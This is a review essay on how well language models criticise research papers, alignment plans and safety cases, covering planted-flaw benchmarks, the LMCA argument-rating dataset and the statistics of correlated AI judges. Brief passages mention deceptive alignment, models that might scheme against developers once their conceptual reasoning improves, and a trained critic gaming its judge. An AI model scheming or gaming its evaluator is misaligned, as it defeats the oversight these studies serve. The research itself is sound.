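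In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. Nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to clarity than the human reviewers did. The share was 15 percentage points lower for GPT-5.4 and 20 points lower for GPT-5-mini. Several models devoted a larger share to reproducibility, meaning whether a paper gives enough detail for others to repeat the work. For GPT-5-mini, that share was 10 points higher than for the human reviewers.

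In *Beyond Human-Likeness*, Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) used ICLR 2025 reviews to study the kind of thinking in each criticism as well as its topic. They separated criticisms of local matters, such as missing information or experimental procedure, from higher-order ones, such as criticisms of a paper's theoretical framing, assumptions, contribution and treatment of its own limits. Human reviewers raised higher-order weaknesses more often than the models did. The models' reviews more often had an explicit argument, and their questions more often asked for explanations or connected several parts of a paper. Telling the models to concentrate on what expert reviewers care about, such as the importance of the problem, narrowed some of the gaps but mainly strengthened the models' existing habits.

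These studies suggest that models put more weight than people do on technical validity, missing comparisons and reproducibility, and less on novelty and framing. Their results differ on clarity, which Shin and colleagues found to be a major concern of both people and models. They also differ on how much the choice of model matters. Shin and colleagues saw much the same pattern in all eight models they tested, whereas Li and colleagues tested more models and found that some, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, chose topics much closer to people's than others did.

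A critic that only repeated human reviews would add nothing, so disagreeing with them is not necessarily a fault. But almost any insider would accept that a request for another comparison or more experimental detail is fair, so making more of these requests is little evidence of independence. Li and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding that models were 4.5 times as likely as people to repeat limitations that a paper's authors had already disclosed. If that still holds for current models, some of the premises a critic lists will be ones the authors have already stated or would readily admit.

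Recent studies comparing human and AI reviewers may understate how much they differ, because some of the human reviewers also use AI. Li and colleagues cite a survey finding that more than half of researchers use AI tools during peer review.

### Planted flaws

Counting topics doesn't show whether a criticism is correct, so researchers plant a known flaw in a good paper and see whether a model finds it. For *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built LimitGen, a benchmark made up partly of such papers. They started from 500 papers on language processing and used GPT-4o to introduce 11 kinds of limitation, including unsuitable datasets, too few comparisons and inaccurate descriptions of earlier work. Human experts chose which kinds suited each paper and checked the results, leaving 1,000 examples.

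For instance, an edit might remove a paper's ablation study, an experiment that takes out one component of a system to see how much it contributes. The model then has to list the paper's major limitations in a named area, here experimental design, and succeeds if it notices that the paper hasn't shown what the component does. Researchers usually aren't told which area to check, so the model's task is considerably easier than theirs. Xu and colleagues found that models did better when they could retrieve related papers, which makes sense for omissions because those papers show what a paper of that type normally includes.

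In *FLAWS* (2025), Xi, Rao and colleagues planted errors that contradict a paper's central claims instead of leaving something out. They took papers accepted at ICML, another machine learning conference, and had either Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 list each paper's main claims. The same model then altered the text so that one claim no longer held, while keeping the paper plausible to a casual reader. Five models read the 713 altered papers and returned up to ten suspect passages for each one, most serious first. The table shows how often a model's first choice, first three choices or full list included the planted error.

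| Model | First choice | First three | Up to ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9% | 19% | 39% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 6% | 16% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 9% | 16% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 13% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 16% | 20% |

One of the altered papers is about reviewers who collude by bidding to review each other's work. The conference in the study assigns papers using a score that depends on T, the similarity between a paper and the reviewer's expertise, and on b, which is 1 if the reviewer bid for the paper and 0 otherwise. The original and altered formulas are:

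original score = ½ × T × 2ᵇ

altered score = ½ × T + 0.1 × b

When T is 0.52, the average in one of the paper's datasets, a bid raises the score from 0.26 to 0.52 under the original formula but only to 0.36 under the altered one. Bids would often be too weak to secure an assignment, so the method no longer supports the claim that undetected colluders can get up to 30% of the papers they want. The altered formula looks ordinary, so a reader has to work through its consequences to see the problem.

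Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged four other passages but missed this one. Grok 4 flagged seven, with the formula listed sixth. Its answer was credited because the wording matched, although a second judge, also a language model, rejected the match. A credited answer therefore shows that a model pointed to the right passage, but not necessarily that it understood the error.

The percentages are low partly because of how Xi and colleagues chose the errors. They had each model make a fresh attempt to find the errors it had planted, and discarded any it found. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors survived the filters up to that point. Because the table covers only these deliberately hard errors, GPT-5's 61% miss rate can't be applied to ordinary papers. GPT-5 later found 31% of its own surviving errors, all of which it had missed before. The scoring was more lenient the second time, but this still suggests that one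 unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a paper is sound.

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested something closer to what a critic of assumptions has to do. They treated a paper as a chain in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support the main findings. They broke one link at a time in 133 accepted papers, producing 391 damaged versions. In one, they changed the claim that a language model beat certain types of earlier system to say that it beat "all existing models". In another, which reported a 5% improvement in accuracy, they added a claim of an even greater 7% improvement that no experiment had shown. In a third, they lowered a consistency score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807, so that it no longer fitted the conclusion drawn from it.

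They also made 540 harmless versions, for example by switching between British and American spelling. A reviewing system that notices broken reasoning should give the damaged papers more comments on soundness, fewer positive remarks and lower scores than the harmless versions. None of the 12 systems they tested showed a significant difference on any of these measures. The best system's gap between the two kinds of version was 0.13 standard deviations, based on the ordinary variation among harmless versions. An artificial reviewer that they told about each flaw added a comment and lowered its score. Its gap was 1.7 standard deviations, so the measures could detect a review that responded to the flaw.

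This result is striking, but it may not apply to current models. The systems used models such as GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which were already ageing when Dycke and Gurevych published the journal version in April 2026. The study had no human reviewers for comparison, and a busy person might also ignore a single exaggerated sentence. The systems also had to write a general review rather than search for errors. Xi and colleagues cite an earlier study of 13 papers in which GPT-4 was better at finding flaws when asked directly to look for them.

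When an automated reviewer assessed both a paper and a harmlessly edited version of it, only 27% to 57% of the distinct points across the two reviews appeared in both, depending on the system. A researcher who runs a critic once on a plan therefore sees one sample from a rather variable set of objections.

Later systems do better. Biswas and colleagues planted 783 flaws in 120 papers from the previous AAAI conference and compared their full system with a single request for a review. The full system's reviews mentioned 64% of the flaws, while those from the single request mentioned 43%.

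| Type of flaw | Single request | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |

The improvement on story flaws is the most relevant to assumptions, because these flaws concern the problem a paper addresses and whether the evidence supports its main claim. The result is also somewhat at odds with Dycke and Gurevych's null finding. The two tests measure different things, but a GPT-5 system that examines the paper's reasoning separately evidently notices many flaws of this general kind. However, GPT-5.4 both planted the flaws and judged whether the reviews had found them, so the test may favour flaws that OpenAI's models readily recognise.

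The low rate for significance has two explanations besides poor reviewing. When two people checked a sample of the planted flaws, they agreed that only three of the seven significance flaws were worth raising in a review. The system also lost some of the flaws it had found, since its significance step mentioned 82 of the 154 significance flaws but the finished reviews mentioned only 69. People who use a multi-step critic should probably read its intermediate notes too, because a summary may leave out an unusual objection.

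In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers. They mapped each paper as a network of claims and evidence, then measured how many steps separated each contradiction from the main claim. Reviewing systems were better at catching contradictions close to the main claim, which is encouraging because those are the most likely to matter to the paper's conclusions. Teo, Yamada and colleagues also report high detection rates for their own system, which reads the paper several times before writing anything. However, some of the contradictions may have been too easy to catch, because human raters thought that 34% of a sample of 50 did not fit the surrounding sentences.

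### Which premises the tests reach

Researchers have tested automated reviewers most thoroughly on stated premises. The altered formula in the collusion paper is printed in full, so a reader can find the error by working out what follows from it. Teo and colleagues' contradictions and most of Dycke and Gurevych's edits can also be found from the text, because the evidence against a claim is elsewhere in the same paper. Performance on these tests depends on competence, and it has improved as models and reviewing systems have.

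The limitations in LimitGen are closer to premises that an author would admit. An author who left out an ablation study was assuming that the component worked as claimed, and would probably concede this as soon as a reviewer raised it. Many of the missing comparisons that models tend to point out are similar. The LimitGen taxonomy mentions "unstated assumptions that may not hold" as a methodological weakness, but none of the 11 kinds of limitation that Xu and colleagues planted is specifically of that type.

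None of these tests measures whether a model can find a shared assumption. Suppose someone applied the same methods to the example plan for making a model honest. They could damage a stated premise by making all the training questions arithmetic while the plan still claims they are varied. They could remove support for an admitted premise by deleting a paragraph in which experts recheck a sample of the labels. But they could not plant the assumption that honesty is a stable property, because the plan already contains it, so the undamaged version that the test treats as sound has the flaw too.

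Dycke and Gurevych use accepted papers to ensure that the original reasoning is sound. This is sensible when the aim is to detect a broken step in an argument, but comparing the original and damaged papers doesn't test premises that both versions share. A benchmark built from a field's accepted papers will therefore tend to treat the field's shared assumptions as correct.

Comparisons with human reviewers may also undervalue challenges to a field's assumptions. Shin and colleagues judged models against the points that mattered most to experts, so a model could lose marks for questioning something no expert had questioned. The AAAI survey was more open, because it asked whether a review raised points the respondent had not considered, and AI reviews did well on that question. But the respondents were members of the field, and someone who held an assumption might have counted a challenge to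 it as wrong or unhelpful instead of recognising it as a good point.

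## Automated critics tried on alignment writing

Automated critics have less to check in alignment writing than in most machine learning papers. Many of the field's central texts are essays and proposals that argue for a conclusion without an experiment, so a tester can't easily plant a wrong formula in one and count how often a model finds it. People have still tried automated critics on such texts, and on related ones such as philosophical arguments and safety documents for drones and particle accelerators.

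### Human critics as a baseline

AI-Plans, a website that collects criticisms of alignment plans, ran prize contests in 2023 in which volunteers criticised published proposals. In the December contest, up to five judges who worked on AI safety scored each anonymised entry out of ten, usually with separate marks for accuracy and communication.

The judges often disagreed. One entry criticised a proposal to rely on mathematical proofs that AI systems are safe. It argued that any such proof describes a simplified version of the world, and that a very capable system might exploit the simplifications. One judge gave it 8.5 for accuracy. Another gave it zero for attacking the wrong premise, because that judge thought no provable statement about a highly capable program would establish that the program was safe.

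Two other entries criticised an OpenAI paper on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The first mostly discussed the paper's tests and the interpretation of its results, and averaged 6.3. The second pointed out that honesty and flattery look the same wherever the supervisor can judge correctly, which is also a problem for the example plan for making a model honest. The OpenAI plan therefore relies on the unstated assumption that training produces honesty more easily than deception. The entry averaged only 3.6. Unclear writing explains some of the difference, and one judge thought the entry used the wrong concepts. The only judge who preferred it said it came slightly closer to the key criticisms. Two entries are just an anecdote, but the spread of scores illustrates how hard it is to find an agreed human verdict to measure a model against.

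### Flaws that models detect but do not state

OpenAI supported AI-assisted evaluation with a summarisation result from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). In that paper, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to imitate criticisms that people had written of short summaries. In one example, a narrator praises a quiet king who does everything himself, and the last line reveals that the king is a character in the video game Minecraft. The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism is that it should mention the game.

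OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports an experiment that included some summaries people had written to be subtly misleading. People who saw eight model-written criticisms found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people working alone.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could estimate the probability that a summary contained any flaw with how well it could describe a flaw in words. Models were better at the first task, and the gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. Each model was trained on both tasks together, so it could in principle use the same information to describe flaws as it used to detect them. Saunders and colleagues concluded that models probably have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their criticisms. Another possibility is that a model recognises poor work from its style without identifying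 a particular flaw.

The 2022 models were in the style of GPT-3 and needed special training to write criticism, whereas current assistants will criticise almost any text on request and can reason at length first. It is unclear whether the gap persists in them. If it does, a critic might raise no objection to a research plan yet still assign a high probability to the plan being flawed.

### RoastMyPost

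RoastMyPost, a free web tool released in December 2025, runs several automated evaluators on a draft blog post. Its early users included many people who write about AI safety. One evaluator checks facts by searching the web, and another looks for fallacies. Others check spelling, links, arithmetic and forecasts. The tool used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for most of its language model work.

Most of the evaluators split a post into chunks and examine each one separately. The fallacy check has a final step that reads the whole post, removes some of the comments and writes a summary. Splitting the post is quick and cheap, but it can separate a claim from its support. The tool repeatedly flagged claims in one user's introduction as unjustified leaps of logic, apparently because the justification came in the second half. It also found two real problems in the same post: a technical sentence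 that didn't mean what the author intended and a superfluous "the".

Splitting a document into chunks makes unstated assumptions especially hard to find, because RAND's method of exposing them draws on passages from the whole plan. A program that processes one passage at a time can't apply that method, and a final step that mainly removes comments won't add the ones that were missed.

The developer said from the start that false alarms were common, and users confirmed it. The developer preferred to show too many possible errors rather than too few. The tool's feedback to one author included two false claims: that the author believed a company in a fictional scenario was real, and that GPT-5 did not exist. One user found it more useful to give Claude the post directly.

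Another user reported that the tool marked the main thesis of a post as false and cited as proof most of the arguments the post was written to rebut. This is partly a failure of competence, since a careful reader would have noticed that the post already discussed those arguments, but the tool's design also makes the error likely. A fact-checker that searches for published opinion on a disputed claim will mostly find the prevailing view, and if it treats that view as the answer, it will mark any challenge to a shared assumption as a factual error. This would happen even if the model had inherited no blind spots from its training.

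Most of these failures could plausibly be fixed. Users suggested a second pass that checks each objection against the whole post, and the developer estimated that a deep review with a stronger model might cost $10 to $50 per 5,000 words. Models have also improved since the release. The complaints are best read as a record of how a low-cost design fails.

### The Alignment journal

The founders of the Alignment journal, a planned journal for alignment research, intend to use AI more cautiously. They think models are still limited on high-level questions that require understanding a long document as a whole, but good at finding smaller mistakes that an expert can check quickly. Their first priority is therefore a tool that helps editors screen submissions. It would look for problems that an editor would confidently recognize after reading a quoted paragraph or two and an explanation of what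 is wrong.

This standard should limit false alarms, but it would also exclude most objections to shared assumptions. A shared assumption may not appear in any paragraph, and an editor who holds it won't readily agree that it is a problem. The founders count neglecting standard counterarguments as a checkable mistake, which is useful, but the field already knows its standard counterarguments.

The journal may also buy a specialised AI report on each paper, for about $30, and show it to the human reviewers only after they submit their own reports, so that it doesn't influence what they look for. The founders cite the AAAI-26 pilot as their main evidence for what such reports can do, and note that nobody independent has systematically compared the commercial services.

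Their most interesting idea for this purpose is to have a model find the reviewers. Ordinary software for matching papers to reviewers relies heavily on who cites whom, so it would miss the connection between two communities that study the same thing in different vocabularies and never cite each other. A language model might recognise the common subject and suggest that they review each other's work. The model only has to locate an outside reviewer, and a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds of an editor's time.

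### Defeaters in safety cases

Engineers who build dangerous systems often have to write an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that safety cases have become prominent in the policies of leading AI developers. It presents a safety case that is partly about deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to have the aims its developers intended.

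A defeater is a reason a claim in such a case may fail. One defeater for the claim that a drone has enough charge to complete its mission is that the battery monitor may be inaccurate. Searching for defeaters is therefore close to searching for load-bearing assumptions, with the advantage that the case already lists its claims.

Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, tested whether GPT-3.5 could find defeaters, or reasons a claim might not hold, in two assurance cases. One case was for a drone's battery and the other was for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. They gave the model one claim at a time, with no other information about either system, and compared its answers with 123 defeaters from human analysts. The model fully identified more than half of these and partly identified more than a third.

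GPT-3.5 missed 17 defeaters, and the researchers found that it had trouble with those that question an implicit assumption. One of the collider claims concerns a 10 MHz signal whose loss causes the protection system to dump the beam. The analysts had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar signal might cause the system to let the beam continue as if it were safe. GPT-3.5 did not question the choice of signal.

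This is the most direct evidence so far that a model can do well on ordinary objections and still miss the underlying premises. The evidence is dated and limited, because GPT-3.5 was far weaker than current models, the pattern comes from 17 cases, and the human analysts knew much more about the collider. The model also produced possibilities the analysts had not considered. When asked for more ways the drone's battery could run out, it suggested dodging attacks by birds, which attack drones quite often.

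*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested later models as reviewers of whole assurance cases, using prompts that restated established review criteria as formal rules. DeepSeek-R1 did best of the four models, followed by GPT-4.1. The reviews were useful, but some described problems that didn't exist and others were too generic to help the person revising the case. The rules are also a checklist, which is poorly suited to finding shared assumptions.

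Human experts have trouble judging defeaters too. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, re-examined 171 model-written defeaters that two safety experts had rated in an earlier study. The experts gave each defeater 0, 1 or 2 for how well it stated the flaw, the place where the flaw arose and the reason it mattered. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa:

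κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the reasons in a case about a car's cruise control, the two experts gave the same score to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Because both gave mostly 2s, chance alone would have produced 57% agreement, so kappa was slightly negative. The highest kappa for any part of either case was 0.442.

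Rohlinger and colleagues respond by training a classifier on the defeaters the experts agreed about. Its ratings are more consistent than the experts', but they may not be more accurate. The training also leaves out the disputed defeaters, which may include the unusual objections that matter most to someone looking for a shared assumption.

### The case for rating arguments

The most developed attempt to measure criticism of this kind is *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), from a small group now at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It concerns "conceptual questions", which have no accessible correct answer and no widely accepted method for finding one, but on which people can make progress by considering arguments. Much of philosophy and many questions about AI risk fit this description.

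A benchmark normally needs correct answers. The group instead asks experts how good an argument is, leaving open whether its conclusion is true. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most total welfare. Bob might object that people's moral intuitions seem to depend on more than consequences, or that the theory has trouble with infinite amounts of welfare. Philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that both objections are reasonable and that the first is more central. If Alice had restricted her theory to finite cases, they could also agree that the second was nearly irrelevant.

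The group supports this by observing that few big philosophical debates have ever been settled, although both sides often agree on which arguments are important. Philosophy textbooks therefore mostly teach arguments. An argument is also easier to judge alongside the text it attacks, because the reader can see which points the author has already answered.

The approach suits the search for assumptions because raters do not need to know whether a premise is false. A rater can recognise that a plan depends on honesty being a stable property, and that an objection gives a good reason to doubt this, without being sure whether honesty is stable.

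### The LMCA rubric

The resulting dataset is called LMCA, for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. Each item has a position, a critique that tries to refute it, and at least one expert's ratings of the critique. Positions range from one line to a long essay. The first version had 951 rated critiques. By August 2026 it had 1,461, covering 560 positions.

Raters score seven qualities from 0 to 1. Centrality is how much of the position would fall if the attacked claims were false, and strength is how far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims. The others are correctness (how much of the critique is true), clarity, dead weight (material that contributes nothing), whether the critique keeps to a single issue, and an overall score. Multiplying the first two gives the proportion by which a reader who had found the position convincing should lower their confidence in it:

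new confidence = old confidence × (1 − centrality × strength)

For example, suppose a position has two independent reasons for its conclusion, each sufficient alone and each with a 50% chance of being right. The conclusion then has a 75% chance of being true. Fully refuting one reason lowers this to 50%, a reduction of one third, so an attack on that reason has a centrality of about 1/3.

Under the rubric, an objection that gives no reason for doubt gets a low strength score unless the premise it challenges is obviously suspect. An assumption shared across a field seldom looks suspect to people in it. For example, the objection "The plan assumes that honesty is a stable property, and this may be wrong" has a centrality of 1, since the example plan collapses without that premise, but its strength is low. It would score much better with supporting evidence, such as a finding that models answer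 the same question differently depending on who seems to be asking.

This rule makes sense for a dataset of arguments, because anybody can write "X may be false" about every sentence in a plan. It is less suitable for scoring a list of assumptions, because an author who has never noticed a premise may benefit from having it named, even without an argument. The outside observers whom RAND's planners consulted often helped in this way.

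Two other rules affect challenges to shared assumptions. A critique gets little credit if its point is "priced in", meaning that anyone who would write the position plainly knows it already. Reminding an author of a premise they would readily admit therefore earns little, but pointing out one they have overlooked can still earn credit. Raters must also judge each objection as if they were meeting it for the first time, so an objection that every alignment researcher knows can score as highly as one that none of them has considered. LMCA was meant to measure the quality of criticism, not its independence from a field.

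### One critique worked through

Many philosophers hold that purely factual premises cannot establish that somebody ought to do something. One position in the dataset is a proposed counterexample with characters from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises appear to be factual, since the first is about what Aunt Dahlia believes and the second is about whether her beliefs are true.

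One critique, that the first premise already contains an "ought", is mistaken. The premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia thinks, and it could be true even if nobody had any moral obligations. Another critique concerns the second premise. For the argument to work, "all her beliefs are true" has to imply that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it, which makes the premise a moral claim in the form of a factual one.

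Three experts rated both critiques. The paper also gives ratings of the first by Claude Opus 4, a leading model in mid-2025.

| Critique and rater | Centrality | Strength | Correctness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on first premise, experts | 1.00 | 0.00–0.10 | 0.00–0.20 | 0.00–0.05 |
| Attack on first premise, Claude Opus 4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Attack on second premise, experts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |

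In its reasoning, Claude noted that the first premise describes a belief, but then decided that it contains hidden moral content and called this a well-known fallacy. Claude seems to have matched the critique to a familiar pattern without checking whether the pattern applied. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, though it was also one of the model's largest errors. Giving a model worked examples in the prompt made it reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

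A critic of research plans faces a larger version of the task in this example. The argument depends on a premise that looks like a plain statement of fact, and the obvious objection addresses the wrong sentence. A researcher who relied on this model to sort objections would have kept the bad objection.

### Weak critiques and a trained judge

About half the critiques in the first version of LMCA were model-written, and these were disproportionately weak. Some made a correct point, apparently by accident, then showed that the model had not understood it. The group warns that a model might score well on the dataset just by detecting such differences between human and machine writing.

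The share of weak critiques in the dataset doesn't show how often a model would produce one if asked to criticise a plan, because the group selected critiques to make the dataset difficult. It generated many, had its best automated judges rate them, and favoured those on which the judges disagreed. It also added some that the judges had rated highly, both rightly and wrongly. People then made the final selection by hand. Most of the models that wrote the critiques are also now out of date.

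A weak critique does more harm if the next model in line admires it. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes how the group trained a judge on its ratings, starting from Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model. The judge gives a single digit from 0 to 9. Instead of taking whichever digit the model happens to produce, the researchers read the probability it assigns to every digit and calculate the average:

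rating = Σ d × p(d)

For instance, if the model assigns a 50% chance each to 6 and 8, the rating is 7. Training pushed these probabilities towards a bell-shaped curve around the expert's rating. Otherwise, a model could have learned to express a middling rating by splitting its probability between the extremes.

One set of critiques held back from training included 58 model-written and 42 human-written critiques that the expert considered very poor. The untrained judge gave 0.9 or more on the 0-to-1 scale to 29% of the model-written critiques but only 10% of the human-written ones. After training, it scored none of them that high. The selection process may have exaggerated the original difference, since it favoured model-written critiques that automated judges tend to overrate.

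Across five such tests, training closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge. The improvement persisted when the researchers had the critiques reworded, so the judge had not merely memorised phrases, though it might still rely on cues that rewording leaves intact. On one of the tests, training for four times as long cut the remaining error by another 30%.

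These results suggest that a model may be better at judging arguments than it normally appears, and that a few hundred good ratings can bring out this ability. The obvious next step would be to train a critic to produce objections that this judge rates highly. The group expects such a critic to exploit the judge's weaknesses, much as a model trained on human approval can learn to please its raters.

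### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues published the Conceptual Reasoning Index with researchers at Anthropic in August 2026 (*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). The index combines three benchmarks, and LMCA is now its largest part.

| Benchmark | What a high score requires | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rating critiques as the experts did | 60% | about 85 |
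| ACCoRD | Logically consistent beliefs and preferences | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Correct answers about decision theory | 20% | about 100 |

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Shifting or rescaling all of a model's ratings doesn't change the correlation, so a judge that rated every critique 0.2 too high would get the same score. That error would matter to someone who wants to know whether a particular objection is serious.

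ACCoRD tests consistency by putting related questions to separate copies of a model. For example, a model should never consider "A and B" more probable than A alone. The index uses 567 such constraints that people have checked. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about situations in which an agent's decision is evidence of how similar agents, such as copies of itself, will decide. Another 130 questions cover a model's attitudes in decision theory and don't count towards the index, because experts disagree about the answers.

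Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on 10 August 2026, at 73.6 with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Random guessing scores 0. The group puts the practical ceiling at about 91, which follows from the table (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91). LMCA's own ceiling is 85 because even an ideal judge would not exactly match noisy human ratings.

The best scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of flattening. Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of DTBench's questions correctly, which leaves little room for improvement on that benchmark. The group loosely estimates that LMCA scores will start to level off around August 2027. Developers have released newer models since these results, and if the trend has held, the best of them score higher.

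A finding from 2025 may already be out of date. Letting models reason at length before rating a critique made little difference then, and the group guessed that training in mathematics and programming did not carry over to philosophy. But in the small comparison that preceded the judge's training, Claude Opus 4.8 made about a quarter fewer ranking errors, weighted by size, when it reasoned first.

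The index measures how well models judge criticism but not how well they write it. The group has a method for testing writing and hopes to add it later. In this method, one model writes a new critique and another rates it after seeing the rubric and some rated examples. For now, a high score is better evidence that a model can sort existing objections than that it can come up with the important one.

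Some people would prefer these scores to rise more slowly. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) argues that current AI systems are already somewhat misaligned, and that they don't scheme, meaning secretly work against their developers, in large part because they are weak at conceptual reasoning. Supporters of the research acknowledge this risk but expect better conceptual reasoning to help safety work more than it adds to the risk. The benchmark scores don't settle the disagreement because they measure a model's ability, not how the model uses it.

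### Whose judgement the scores reflect

Very few people rated the critiques in LMCA. Emery Cooper, a researcher in the group, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, and Caspar Oesterheld, a decision theorist in the same group, rated those 16. A few colleagues and associates rated smaller portions. A model that reaches the ceiling on LMCA has therefore learned to judge arguments approximately as Cooper and a few people close to her do.

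Raters spent 5 to 15 minutes on each short critique, and the rating page did not show who had written it. In one exercise, four to six people independently rated about 50 critiques, then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours. They were told to change a rating only in response to an argument, not just because others disagreed. Only three large disagreements remained. In at least one case, raters who held opposite views about a critique's conclusion largely agreed about its strength, which is good evidence for rating arguments separately from conclusions.

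But raters, like conference committees, may also agree because they share an assumption. The group estimates the ceiling from how closely its own raters agree, so if they all took a false premise for granted, both their agreement and the ceiling would be higher.

The disagreements that remained after discussion suggest where background beliefs matter. One concerned a critique of the position that poverty does not reduce a person's freedom, because only interference by other people can. The critique used a comparison between someone born without legs and someone whose government removed their legs at birth to suggest that the two are equally unfree. Raters scored its strength from 0.30 to 0.83, depending largely on how compelling they found the comparison. Cooper and colleagues found that raters disagreed over intuitions like this much less often than over what a text meant, but they acknowledge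 that other raters might have produced different results.

Suppose the dataset included the example plan for making a model honest, along with a critique arguing that honesty depends on the situation. Raters who had always thought of honesty as a property that a model either has or lacks might find the argument strained and rate its strength at 0.2. A psychologist might rate it at 0.7. A model that had absorbed the alignment field's way of talking would gain points by agreeing with the raters, but one that agreed with the psychologist would lose points. One such item would hardly affect a model's overall score, but if raters had the same blind spot on many items, models would score higher for sharing it.

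How often this happens is unknown, but there are reasons to think it is limited. The rubric gives no credit for appeals to authority, so a rater can't dismiss a critique simply because experts reject its conclusion. Most of the dataset is also about subjects other than alignment. According to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the announcement of an early version, only a small minority of items concerned AI safety or decision theory, although the group planned to increase that share. Assumptions peculiar to alignment can't affect ratings of an argument about voting systems. But because most items are about other subjects, a good LMCA score is only indirect evidence of how a model will judge a challenge to alignment's premises.

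The other two benchmarks do not fill this gap. A model that firmly accepts a false premise and reasons from it consistently can get full marks on ACCoRD. DTBench's capability questions have definite answers, but Oesterheld wrote most of them, Cooper checked them all, and by design they exclude points on which decision theorists disagree. The index is a good measure of whether a model can follow and assess a difficult argument. A researcher choosing a critic could reasonably use it to rule out incompetent models, then look elsewhere for evidence of independence.

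## Choosing the models: how many independent opinions a panel gives

A researcher who has found several competent models still has to decide which to ask and how often. The easiest option is to give the plan to one model repeatedly. Another is to ask models from several companies. A third is to look for models whose training differs more deeply, such as one trained without writing about AI or one trained only on old text. How much each option adds depends on how often the critics miss the same problems.

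### Error correlation and the effective number

Suppose two judges answer the same questions and each is wrong on a share e of them. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on e² of the questions. The error correlation, ρ, measures the excess over that:

share both wrong = e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

A ρ of 0 means the judges' errors are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 means the judges always err together. Two judges who are each wrong 30% of the time would both be wrong on 9% of questions if they were independent. With a ρ of 0.44, they would both be wrong on about 18%.

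Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information overlapping answers carry, because interviewing ten members of one family tells a pollster less than interviewing ten strangers. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive it for AI judges. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between judges is ρ, the error in the average of n judges has variance

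σ² × (1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × ρ)

Fully independent judges would reduce the variance to σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The denominator is called the design effect. Nine judges with a ρ of 0.44 are equivalent to 9/4.52, or about two, independent judges. Three judges with a ρ of 0.78 are equivalent to 3/2.56, or about 1.2. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so no panel with an average correlation of 0.44 can be equivalent to more than about 2.3 independent judges. Doubling the panel of nine would raise its effective number only from 1.99 to 2.12, while halving the correlation would raise it to about 3.3.

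The formula applies to averages and votes, but a researcher usually pools the critics' objections, so only one critic needs to notice the false premise. The same overlap still limits what a second critic adds. If each of two critics misses a shared assumption 90% of the time, both miss it 81% of the time if they are independent and 85% of the time if ρ is 0.44.

### Asking one model again

Repeating the request turns up some new objections, but one that the model rarely makes stays rare.

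*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared repeated answers from one strong model with answers from different models of similar accuracy. The error correlation was 0.80 for the repeated answers and 0.42 for the different models. By the formula, nine answers from the one model count as about 1.2 independent judges, and answers from nine different models count as about 2.1. Combining three different models was also 2.7 percentage points more accurate, on average, than combining three answers from the best one. On mathematics problems, the advantage was smaller and not statistically significant.

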